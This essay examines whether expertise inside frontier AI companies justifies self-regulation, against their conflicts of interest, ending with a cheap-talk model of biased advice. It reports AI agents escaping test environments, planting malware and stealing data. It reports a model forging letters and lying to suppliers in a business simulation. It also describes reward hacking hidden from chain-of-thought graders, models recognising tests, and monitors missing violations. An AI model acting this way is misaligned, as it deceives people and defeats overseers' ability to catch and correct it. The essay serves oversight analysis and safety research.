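# Technical expertise inside frontier AI companies and conflicts of interest in AI oversight

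## What is the argument about?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, most of them American, and the people who understand the models best mostly work for those companies. Governments and outside bodies that want to oversee frontier AI need what these people know, but the companies gain or lose from what the overseers decide. Some people conclude that the companies should do most of the overseeing themselves because they understand the technology, while others conclude that people outside the companies should learn it.

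Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023 that he would much rather have the current companies "define reasonable boundaries" for AI than leave the job to government. He argued that "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible" (Al-Sibai, *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*), and that nobody in government could get it right. He also worried that early government rules are always restrictive (Hetzner, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*). He preferred an agreement among the main companies not to race each other to the bottom.

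A month earlier, in April, Schmidt had made a weaker claim. Fortune (2023) quoted him as expecting a "clumsy" response from government because very few people there understood the technology. A government can hire people who do, but hiring won't help if, as he said in May, no outsider can understand AI. The April claim is much easier to believe, but it supports deferring to industry only until government catches up. The May claim also seems hard to reconcile with Schmidt's own career, since he had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body that advised the government on AI.

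Semafor contrasted his view with those of Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who were both asking for regulation that same month. But the idea behind his remark has lasted. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* says the case for letting the companies lead was reasonable at the time, because they understood their systems best and ordinary regulation could not keep pace. Early state laws in California and New York reflected this reasoning by basing their requirements on the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves.

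The standard objection is that this puts the fox in charge of the henhouse. Grammarist's *Fox guarding the hen house* traces the image to a 1589 text and explains it as giving the job of protecting something to a person who shouldn't be trusted with it. One of its examples is an industry that makes and enforces its own safety rules with no government oversight. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation nonprofit Humane Intelligence, made a similar comparison in Marketplace's *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?* (2023), saying it is like asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change.

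Chowdhury's comparison with oil companies is better than the proverb about the fox guarding the henhouse. The proverb is about trust and leaves out the problem Schmidt raised, that the people with the motive to cheat also have the knowledge. A farmer doesn't need a fox's knowledge, but anyone planning to use less oil would be foolish not to consult oil companies, which know a great deal about it. Chowdhury wanted a body that involved the AI companies without depending on their goodwill.

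### The premises

Without the proverb, the argument rests on these claims:

1. Overseers need deep technical knowledge of frontier models.
2. Most of that knowledge sits inside a few companies.
3. Those companies gain or lose by what the overseers decide.

How much technical knowledge oversight requires is open to dispute. History offers some support for Schmidt. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, describes how American legislatures responded to the elevator with detailed statutes on rope strength and brakes. Many states barred anyone under eighteen from operating an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet a minute, a little over two miles an hour. The article blames such laws partly on a poor grasp of the technology. But it recommends relying on general legal principles, such as the duty to take reasonable care, which judges can apply to a new machine without knowing how to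 build it. So even someone who thinks legislators know too little to write good technical rules need not leave regulation to the manufacturers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, cites a warning that the belief that only those who *fully* understand a technology can regulate it gives industry an opening for undue influence. Regulators of aircraft and medicines don't fully understand what they regulate either.

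The concentration of knowledge inside the companies is less controversial. Economists call it an information asymmetry when one party to a decision knows much more about it than the other. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) says that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs now go straight into the private sector. In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) agree that most expertise in frontier safety is inside the companies. But they also say that outside organisations already have much of the relevant talent, and that no system yet requires and pays for its use. Both claims can be true, but if outside organisations already have much of the talent, Schmidt's "no way" is hard to defend.

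A conflict of interest is an interest that could sway someone's judgement on a matter they are trusted to judge, whether or not it does, so pointing one out doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many views about AI safety in the industry are "very genuinely held". He still thought commercial considerations were a major factor, because cheaper models, many of them Chinese, threaten the leading American companies, and strict safety rules might slow those rivals down. A sincere belief that happens to be profitable is harder for an outsider to discount than a lie, partly because it may be correct.

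### Two conclusions from the same facts

Schmidt concludes in favour of self-regulation, in which an industry or company sets and enforces its own rules. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on ways of governing AI models in use, defines self-regulation by the lack of any legal authority to compel compliance. A voluntary body can bind its members but not a company that stays out. This makes it different from a self-regulatory organisation such as FINRA, through which American stockbrokers police themselves. According to an article in Lawfare, FINRA has statutory power, compulsory membership and government supervision, all of which the AI industry's own forum lacks.

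Freedman and Hadfield see the same concentration of expertise as a reason to strengthen external oversight, meaning checks by people, inside or outside government, whom the checked company does not employ or direct. They want licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to audit the developers. Freedman has a stake in this proposal because he runs the nonprofit Fathom. According to LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Fathom turned one version of the idea into model legislation.

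Each conclusion depends on an assumption that isn't among the premises. Deferring to the companies makes sense only if their interests are close enough to the public's, or if something else (competition, reputation, the fear of lawsuits) keeps them honest. Building expertise elsewhere makes sense only if outsiders can acquire it without coming to depend on the companies for information, staff or income.

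This kind of dependence can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. Capture can happen without bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that regulators find it hard not to defer to firms that know far more than they do. Capture through reliance on the industry's facts and analysis is called information capture, and the paper counts it as a reason against a central government regulator for AI. Schmidt used the same gap in knowledge to argue that government would regulate badly because it understood too little, while the concern here is that government would listen too much to those who understand. Private evaluators who get their facts from the companies face the same difficulty, so the argument for moving oversight out of government is incomplete without an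 explanation of how they would avoid it.

### Who is involved

The main frontier companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Most belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023 to develop and share safety practices.

In the United States, a small centre in the Commerce Department tests frontier models, often before their release. The Biden administration created it as the AI Safety Institute in 2023, some months after Schmidt's interview. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the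 US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre works through voluntary agreements with the companies and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work for the British government. It has a larger budget but also has no regulatory powers.

METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do, is the best-known private evaluator and has had access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Apollo Research and SecureBio are other outside organisations with expertise in evaluating AI risks.

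These bodies are evidence against Schmidt's claim, taken literally. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the American centre as short of money and authority but rich in technical talent. It names Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. So somebody in government does understand the technology, but he learned much of it in the industry, which is roughly what we would expect if, as the argument assumes, knowledge is concentrated there.

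The question became pressing in 2026 because of a run of serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped their test environments, in one case breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Companies promised to admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for some to work permanently inside the laboratories. The Trump administration preferred voluntary measures. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that President Trump endorsed outside audits in the White House Accord of September 2026, which has no legal force, but that his administration still held the companies responsible for policing themselves.

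### Four jobs that the dispute runs together

AI oversight involves at least four jobs: supplying facts about the models, drafting rules, testing whether companies comply, and deciding what risk is acceptable. A company's stake does different damage in each, but people on both sides often talk as if oversight were one job, to be given to insiders or kept from them. Business Standard's *AGI safety paradox* raises part of this with the question of who gets to design safeguards, enforce them and decide what counts as acceptable.

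Nobody can supply all the facts without the companies. The danger is omission more than falsehood. A company can report truthfully on every test it mentions and leave out the one that went badly, and outsiders are unlikely to notice the absence of a result they never knew existed. Freedman and Hadfield complain that the public knows about the 2026 incidents only because the companies chose to reveal them. This is slightly overstated, because Hugging Face's own security team had noticed the intrusion there, but it holds better for incidents whose victims noticed nothing. It would be absurd to exclude insiders from supplying facts, but overseers can require disclosure, punish concealment and investigate for themselves where possible.

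Drafting rules also takes technical knowledge, but other people can read a draft and object to it. A rule may be technically sound and still favor its author, by covering what rivals do or by leaving out what the author would find expensive. In 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for governing AI, and Amodei called for binding regulation modeled on aviation. *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), a Los Angeles Times commentary, replies that the industry welcomes regulation as long as the industry has designed it. This charge about motive does not show that any particular proposal is bad. To show that, a critic has to know enough to see what the proposal omits, so outside expertise matters even if insiders draft the rules.

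The henhouse proverb applies best to compliance testing. Ashootosh Chand, a partner at the accounting firm Grant Thornton Bharat, told Business Standard that developers should run their own safety evaluations because they are often best placed to know how their models fail, but he saw a tension when the same organisation also certifies the results. In medicine, drug companies conduct clinical trials of their own products, but the Food and Drug Administration sets the framework, and the companies don't have the final say on whether the results are good enough. An AI overseer can likewise rely heavily on a company's testing without letting the company judge the results. That requires people outside the company who can recognise when a test makes a model look safer than it is.

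Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone carry out a cyberattack and how much a safeguard would reduce that chance, but deciding how much risk to accept in return for the benefits depends on what people value and on who gets hurt. In October 2026 Altman told *Politico* that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. He may be right, as people do accept road deaths for the sake of cars. But knowing how a model works would not make him right, and his company gets part of the benefit while strangers may bear the harm. Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, objects for this reason to letting the companies that profit be the only ones to assess the risks and decide how much of them society should bear.

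Schmidt argued that the companies should define the "reasonable boundaries" because outsiders cannot understand "what is possible". Setting a reasonable boundary partly means judging how much danger other people should live with. If he were entirely right about what outsiders can understand, the companies would have a strong claim to be heard first on what their models can do, but they would still need a separate argument for setting the boundaries.

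## What do company staff know about their models that outsiders do not?

An engineer at Google DeepMind and a university professor of machine learning have read many of the same papers, and both can explain how a language model predicts text and how further training turns it into an assistant. The engineer mostly knows more about particular models, such as what data went into one, how it behaved in last week's tests and what went wrong during its training.

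Much of what company staff know is information that the company could write down and send to a regulator today, though Schmidt talked as if it were a matter of understanding, which outsiders either have or lack. Other parts don't fit in a document, because the overseer needs to use the model or search the records. The rest is skill that people gain only by training large models. A law can't give regulators that skill, though it can make a company hand over a document or open its records.

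### Documents, access and experience

Company staff use new models before the public can. When Google announced its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, its engineers were already using it for daily work such as debugging and moving large codebases, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Outside Google, a group of trusted cybersecurity specialists got it first. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reported that those specialists and Google's own teams would also get a version without the guardrails against hacking. To find out what such a model can do, an overseer must either get access to it or trust someone who has access.

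Staff also learn things from daily use that a short test does not show. Google employees anonymously told Bloomberg that Gemini 4 Argon was weaker at some real programming tasks than its benchmark scores suggested, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026). Google called this inaccurate, and its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, cited thousands of enthusiastic comments from staff. The company had a head start on this question only until the wider release, when programmers elsewhere could judge the model for themselves.

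Staff keep their head start over outsiders longer when the question is about the company's own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI is automating some parts of the company's AI research without significantly speeding up the whole. An outsider couldn't check this by using Argon, and would have to see internal records and talk to the researchers.

Documents could convey most of what staff know about training data and methods, but the companies publish little of it. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores developers item by item on what they disclose, and its *Google Transparency Report* gives Google a point for naming its web crawlers and explaining how site owners can opt out. This helps a newspaper keep its articles out of the training data, but an overseer learns very little from it about what a model was trained on. In *Gemini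 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the 217-page safety report, wanted more detail on Google's safeguards and attributed the vagueness to trade secrets. Google could give those details to a regulator that can keep them confidential, without revealing them to its rivals.

Answering some questions about training also requires copies of the model saved at different stages. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, found that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from the combination of pretraining, in which the model learns from a vast body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results, seemed to matter less. This result is public, but outsiders would need the saved copies to test it.

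Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and companies search this text for signs of misbehaviour. Staff can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally at each step, and build detectors for particular patterns in them. Customers usually get neither the chain of thought nor the activations. A user on Google's developer forum complained in *Massive Regression* that Google had replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries, which left the user guessing where the model had misunderstood a request. A company can publish excerpts from its reasoning records, but an overseer will also need access to the full records to look for things that the company did not think of or did not want to find.

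Company staff also have access to incident logs and records of what users do. The Google DeepMind team could run automated graders over 50,000 randomly chosen, anonymised prompts from real users, and no university has comparable data for Gemini. But staff don't always know what their records contain. Freedman and Hadfield recount that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, which nobody at Anthropic had noticed at the time. The models could get online because a contractor had set up a test environment wrongly, and they planted malware at one of the companies and took data from another. An outside investigator with access to the logs might have found this sooner. METR (2026) has since examined the reasoning of OpenAI's agents from the week of the Hugging Face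 attack.

Test results are the easiest kind of inside knowledge to share because they are already written down, or nearly so. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the developer's report on a model's abilities, limits and test results. Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such information. A spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release, so it had results that outsiders did not.

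A longer report does not always fix this, because readers also need to know the test conditions to interpret a score. Mowshowitz praised the length of the Argon report but often could not tell what its scores meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with one older Gemini model on some measures and with another on others, so that Argon always came out ahead. Evaluators told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that no standards govern what such reports include.

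Some of what staff know comes from experience, which the company could not hand over even if it wanted to. Engineers who have managed many large training runs learn which faults matter and which have no lasting effect. People who train only small models can't get the same practice, since a fault that is harmless in a short run may do a lot of harm in a very long one. Staff take this knowledge with them when they leave, often to another AI company. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for Google DeepMind's work on proteins, left for Anthropic, and days later Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead the Gemini team, announced that he was going to OpenAI.

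### Google's misplaced penalty

In October 2026, Google disclosed a training accident that involves nearly all of these kinds of knowledge. Understanding it requires some background on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Models often learn to raise the score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model may write a program that passes the tests but does not work.

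A model's written reasoning often reveals a shortcut, because the model discusses it before taking it. If the grader reads the reasoning and deducts points for discussing shortcuts, the model can score better either by no longer taking them or by taking them without writing about them, and the grader rewards both equally.

Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa of Google presented the company's safety work on Argon in a public post (Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the relevant passage of the full report. Google had looked back at a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty of this kind had accidentally reached the reasoning. Over the course of the run:

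- features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking rose by 26 percent
- hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61 percent
- the share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, although it comes from one small run and one comparison.

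If the 26 percent rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were about 126 at the end. The silent ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. Somebody who only counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have seen the count fall by more than half and concluded that the model was improving.

Without Google's disclosure, an outsider could not have detected anything, because the model never left the company. If Google had released a model trained in this way, customers might have noticed shortcuts in its work. But they would have had no earlier version from the same run to compare it with, and a summary of the reasoning would not have shown what the reasoning left out. An evaluator with the finished model's full reasoning could have counted the shortcuts it didn't mention and arrived at about 36 percent. To find out whether an accident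 had caused the omissions or whether models of this sort always behave that way, the evaluator would also have needed an early copy of the model, a record of what the grader could see, and the comparison run.

Google had all of this, and interpreting it takes competence but no experience of running a frontier laboratory. So access would have been enough for an outsider who knew what to ask for. Outsiders could know this because researchers have studied the general effect on a small scale. In one experiment in *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a model solved puzzles about which objects set off a detector. The researchers penalised it for using the word "detector" in its final output and checked whether the word also became rarer in its reasoning, which they had not penalised. As the title indicates, pressure on the output alone can change the reasoning. An overseer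 who has read this would ask Google about pressure on the output as well as accidental penalties.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally let the systems that score their models during training read the models' reasoning. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A technical error had exposed the reasoning in about 8 percent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error had affected two earlier models. Redwood knew this because Anthropic had disclosed it. In the same article, Redwood applauded OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then announced that scoring systems in some of its own training had also been able to read the reasoning. So specialists who follow this question closely had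 no way to tell whether a company had the problem. OpenAI itself did not know until it built a system to scan its past training runs.

Redwood thought that Anthropic's error would have been easy to catch. Someone could have read 100 random examples of the scoring system's input and looked for reasoning that should not have been there. Because the error affected 8 percent of episodes, this check would miss it only about once in 4,000 attempts. An earlier Anthropic error had affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, and the same check would almost certainly have missed it. For such rare errors, Redwood suggested an automated test in which a program changes only the reasoning and checks whether the score changes. An outside inspector could run either check without having trained a large model.

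OpenAI showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings about accidentally grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and Redwood published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agreed that the accident had done little damage, and thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra worry. The reviewer had at first struggled to evaluate key claims for lack of information, so OpenAI added answers to the most important questions. It still did not reveal how much reinforcement learning it had done, because that is commercially sensitive.

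The faulty grader scored only 1.5 percent of the attempts by one of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking, but if the total number of attempts was enormous, that share could still involve more training than almost all the published experiments on the problem. Outsiders could get the missing total from a document, but they would still lack a feel for how weak pressures add up over a very large run. The reviewer assumed that the effect grows in proportion to the number of affected attempts, knew of no strong evidence against this, and added that frontier teams "probably know much more about this."

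The reviewer also considered how much to trust OpenAI where it had given no evidence. Readers who assumed the best would find OpenAI's conclusion very reasonable, while those who assumed that OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure them would find it not at all convincing. The conclusion depended this much on trust because information was missing, even though the reviewer understood the technology well.

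### How concentrated is this knowledge?

People gain this skill by training large models, so it is concentrated in organizations with the computing power to do that. Hatheway writes that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power. Universities led AI research a decade ago, but they cannot match company pay. Academics who stay often depend on corporate partnerships for computing power, and Hatheway writes that this dependence shapes the questions they ask.

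These figures cover more than frontier AI companies. Private owners include cloud providers and many firms that have never built a frontier model, and the nearly 70 percent of new PhDs who enter the private sector include people who join banks and start-ups. The number of people who have recently helped train a frontier model must be far smaller than either figure suggests, and nearly all of them work, or recently worked, for a handful of companies.

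DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has published the weights of its models, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. Anybody with suitable hardware can run these models, read their full reasoning, inspect their activations and train them further. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, so an overseer can't use them to find out what the newest American model can do. But they are good enough for studying general problems such as silent reward hacking, and for training people to recognise those problems. The weights do not come with the training records or incident logs, so the developer still knows more than anyone else.

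### What the builders do not know

Anthropic had every kind of access to its own models, but it wrote in an assessment of its cybersecurity incidents that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of such severe misalignment. It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules. It also wrote that finding the most concerning behaviours before release remains difficult.

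Testers find only what they think to test for. Cheng gives the example of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. A model with that ability could keep incriminating material out of its chain of thought. Nobody knew about the ability when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet. Google's staff had the model, its reasoning and its activations, so they could have tested for the ability if they had thought of it.

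Builders also disagree with one another, as Google's did over whether Argon was any good at programming. They disagree more about the future. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, wrote that "Nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen from here" and that even the experts disagree (Hindustan Times). He also wrote that progress was outpacing understanding of the technology. His admission deserves some weight because he had as much inside knowledge as anyone. He may know more than the public about present models, but that knowledge does not help him much in forecasting. Outsiders therefore need not defer to a company's staff about the effects of AI ten years from now as they would about last month's training run.

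The relevant experts on many of the questions that overseers face have never worked at an AI company. For example, people who study teenagers are better placed to find out whether a chatbot leaves teenagers lonelier, and they would need the company's usage data more than its engineers. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that expertise in governing AI requires more than closeness to the technology. It also requires the ability to work out how technical mechanisms affect society through institutions and their incentives. The paper mostly asserts this rather than demonstrating it, but it is hard to see how knowing the size of a training run would help anyone predict what employers will do with the model.

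AI developers also find legal requirements hard to interpret, according to *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), a paper about European "sandboxes", programmes in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Developers are experts at building their systems but may be unable to assess them beyond immediate measures of performance. The national authorities that supervise them have limited technical expertise in assessing AI, and in some countries none. The paper therefore brings in independent technical assessors who also know the legal requirements. It covers AI developers in general, and a frontier company can afford better lawyers and testers than most of them. But building models and assessing them are separate skills at large companies too, and a company may be much better at the first.

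### What outsiders have found

Some outsiders understand frontier models well enough to keep finding out important things about them. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), for instance, describes a UK AI Security Institute test of how well one model can monitor another. In a simulated security exercise, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra read records of actions by an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in cases where the earlier model had committed a violation. It failed to flag 19 percent of these cases, and 51 percent when the institute also gave it the full written reasoning.

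The drop is surprising because one would expect a monitor with more information to do better. The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. A plausible explanation may also have made a violation look innocent. OpenAI's published account does not give the number of records or explain the drop, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But the result matters to any company that relies on one of its models to watch another. The institute needed access to do this work, and OpenAI temporarily limited that access by asking the institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

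Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, ran Google's Argon through its Vending-Bench 2 test, which puts a model in charge of a simulated vending-machine company and ranks it by the money in the bank at the end. Argon came third, behind two OpenAI models. When Andon Labs examined how Argon had made its money, it found that the model had forged confirmation letters, refused refunds for defective goods, exploited mistakes in invoices and lied to suppliers. In one published stretch of reasoning, Argon decided to ignore a customer's refund request because paying would lower its final score. Outsiders can recognise that this behaviour is wrong without knowing how Google trained the model.

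Outsiders have also corrected insiders' interpretations of their own experiments. In April 2025 Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether the models mentioned a hint when it had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent, which suggested that written reasoning is often a poor guide to what a model is doing. In a July 2026 conference paper, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued that a hint can shape a model's written reasoning without being mentioned in it. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful because they didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures. Anthropic's percentages still stand, but they are weaker evidence of unfaithful reasoning than many readers supposed.

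It is not always clear who counts as an outsider. Conmy works at Google DeepMind, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) used a method that anyone with ordinary access to the models could repeat. The researchers asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate reached 13 percent for one model in commercial use, but was only 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for a version of Claude that reasons at length.

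IBM builds AI models but is not a frontier company. In IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, researchers from IBM and the University of Notre Dame report that shortcuts a model learns during training carry over to new tasks, and that other models can pick them up. They also found that the behaviour becomes more frequent as models become more capable. If this is also true of frontier models, a fault in one training run is worth disclosing even if the company never releases the model.

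The researchers did not need access to a frontier company's training runs for any of these findings. They tested finished models or, in IBM's case, ran their own training experiments. The accidents at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI happened during the companies' own training, so outsiders learned only what the companies told them about those accidents.

### Doing the work and talking about it

In *Expertise Revisited I* (2016), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans return to their earlier idea of interactional expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while people with interactional expertise cannot, but have talked with practitioners for so long that they can discuss the work as competently as a practitioner. Collins acquired interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics, which he studied as a sociologist for decades. In one test, he and a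 physicist each answered technical questions in writing, and the physicists who judged the answers could not tell which were his.

Collins and Evans trace the idea partly to Steven Epstein's research on AIDS activists, who learned enough medical science to argue with researchers about the design of drug trials and win some of the arguments. They also draw on the case of British sheep farmers after the Chernobyl disaster. The farmers knew their land and flocks, but government scientists ignored them, partly because the farmers did not use the scientists' technical language. The farmers had relevant contributory expertise but lacked interactional expertise. A hospital or school that uses AI may be in much the same position when it deals with an AI company.

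Most of what an overseer does calls for interactional expertise. An inspector who has never trained Gemini should still notice from Google's account of its accident that a count of suspicious words is a bad measure of honesty, and should ask what the grader could see. Redwood's reviewer questioned OpenAI in a similar way, got answers, and got stuck only where the question depended on how very large training runs behave. However, people acquire interactional expertise by spending time with practitioners, most of whom work for the companies.

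Rost's April 2026 paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, implies that regulators increasingly need more than the ability to discuss models competently. Rost starts from the premise that overseers must be able to evaluate independently what they oversee, which is possible with simple systems. American courts use a statistical tool called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A trade secret prevents outsiders from checking the tool, but a court or legislature could order the company to reveal it. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges. Frontier models are harder to evaluate because they can often recognise tests, with up to 80 percent accuracy in one study that Rost cites, and behave differently in them. Tests can also show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. Rost concludes that even full access to a model's weights and training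 logs would not solve the problem.

Rost offers this as a hypothesis. The evidence is a comparison of six existing or proposed oversight systems, which Rost alone rated. The systems for the most capable AI also tend to have the weakest legal powers, and Rost accepts that the comparison cannot separate the effect of capability from the effect of weak powers. The frontier companies' voluntary commitments score badly, but they might score just as badly if the companies made a much simpler product.

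Rost also writes that an inspector must be as capable as a system to verify its capabilities, which is too strong, because checking is often easier than doing. Andon Labs did not have to be better than Argon at running a business to catch it cheating, just as a bank examiner need not be a better trader than the people whose books they examine. The argument works better for abilities that a model hides, since the examiner then has no record of them to check.

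But where Rost is right, the company's engineers face the problem too. They can build the model, which a regulator cannot, but that does not tell them how it would behave if it believed nobody was watching. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they think they are unobserved. Having the people who build the models evaluate them would not restore that ability.

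## How far can an expert with a stake be relied on?

A company may gain by giving a regulator a slanted answer even when its engineers know the correct one. But a regulator that ignores the company for this reason loses the engineers' knowledge. Economists have worked out how much of that knowledge the regulator can still get, mostly by building on Crawford and Sobel (1982). *Strategic Information Transmission* analyzes "cheap talk", meaning advice that the expert loses nothing by giving and that the listener cannot check.

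### A model of biased advice

Suppose a regulator must decide how permissive to be about a new AI model, on a scale from 0 (no use allowed) to 1 (no restrictions). The safe level is t. The company knows t, while the regulator knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the regulator chooses a, its loss is (a − t)², so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1. The company wants a higher level, t + b, and the regulator knows the company's bias, b.

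If the company's bias b were 0.1 and the regulator believed any number it heard, the company would add 0.1 to the true value t. The regulator would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the company would add 0.2, and soon the numbers would mean nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that the company can credibly report only which of a few ranges t lies in.

Here there are two ranges, with a boundary c at 0.3. The regulator chooses the middle of whichever range the company reports, which is c/2 for "below c" and (1 + c)/2 for "above c". A company whose t is exactly c must be indifferent between the two messages, so the level it wants, c + 0.1, has to lie halfway between the regulator's two choices. Setting c + 0.1 equal to that halfway point, (1 + 2c)/4, gives c = 0.3, or ½ − 2b in general.

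The regulator therefore chooses either 0.15 or 0.65. If t is 0.25, the company would like 0.35. It would exaggerate slightly if it could, but the only lie available would lead the regulator to choose 0.65, which is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is, so the company tells the truth. A third range won't fit, because each range must be 4b wider than the one below it (Wolitzky, 2024, *Lecture 4*). With b = 0.1, three ranges would take up more than 1.2 on a scale of length 1.

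The warning "below 0.3" narrows t to 30 percent of the scale, while the reassurance "above 0.3" leaves 70 percent open. So an expert's warning is more precise when it goes against the expert's own interest. A regulator learns a good deal from a company that says its model needs tight restrictions, but a company that says its model is fine has only ruled out the worst cases.

This lesson can reverse if the expert chooses what to find out. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) models an expert who must spend resources to get information before giving advice. The expert then passes on everything it has learned, but one who wants a high number can be more precise when recommending a high number. The bias affects what the expert chooses to learn. An AI company also decides which tests to run on its models, so a regulator should ask about tests the company never ran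 as well as results it withheld.

### Letting the company decide

Instead of asking for advice, the regulator could let the company choose the level itself, either freely or up to a ceiling. The table gives the regulator's average loss under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator decides without advice | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| Regulator decides after hearing the company | 0.0308 | 0.0833 |
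| Company decides freely | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| Company decides, up to a ceiling of 1 − b | 0.0087 | 0.0540 |

When t is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of width w and the regulator picks the middle, its average loss is w²/12. Without advice, the range is the whole scale, which has width 1, so the average loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. With advice at b = 0.1, the regulator faces the narrow range 30 percent of the time, with an average loss of 0.3²/12, and the wide range 70 percent of the time, with an average loss of 0.7²/12. The overall average is 0.0308. If the company decides freely, it always overshoots by b, so the loss is b², or 0.0100.

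With a ceiling of 0.9, the company gets the level it wants when t is below 0.8, and the regulator loses b² as before. When t is above 0.8, the company stops at 0.9, the level the regulator would choose if it knew only that t lay between 0.8 and 1. The regulator's average loss is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.0087. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) proved that no other rule does better in this model, even one that uses chance.

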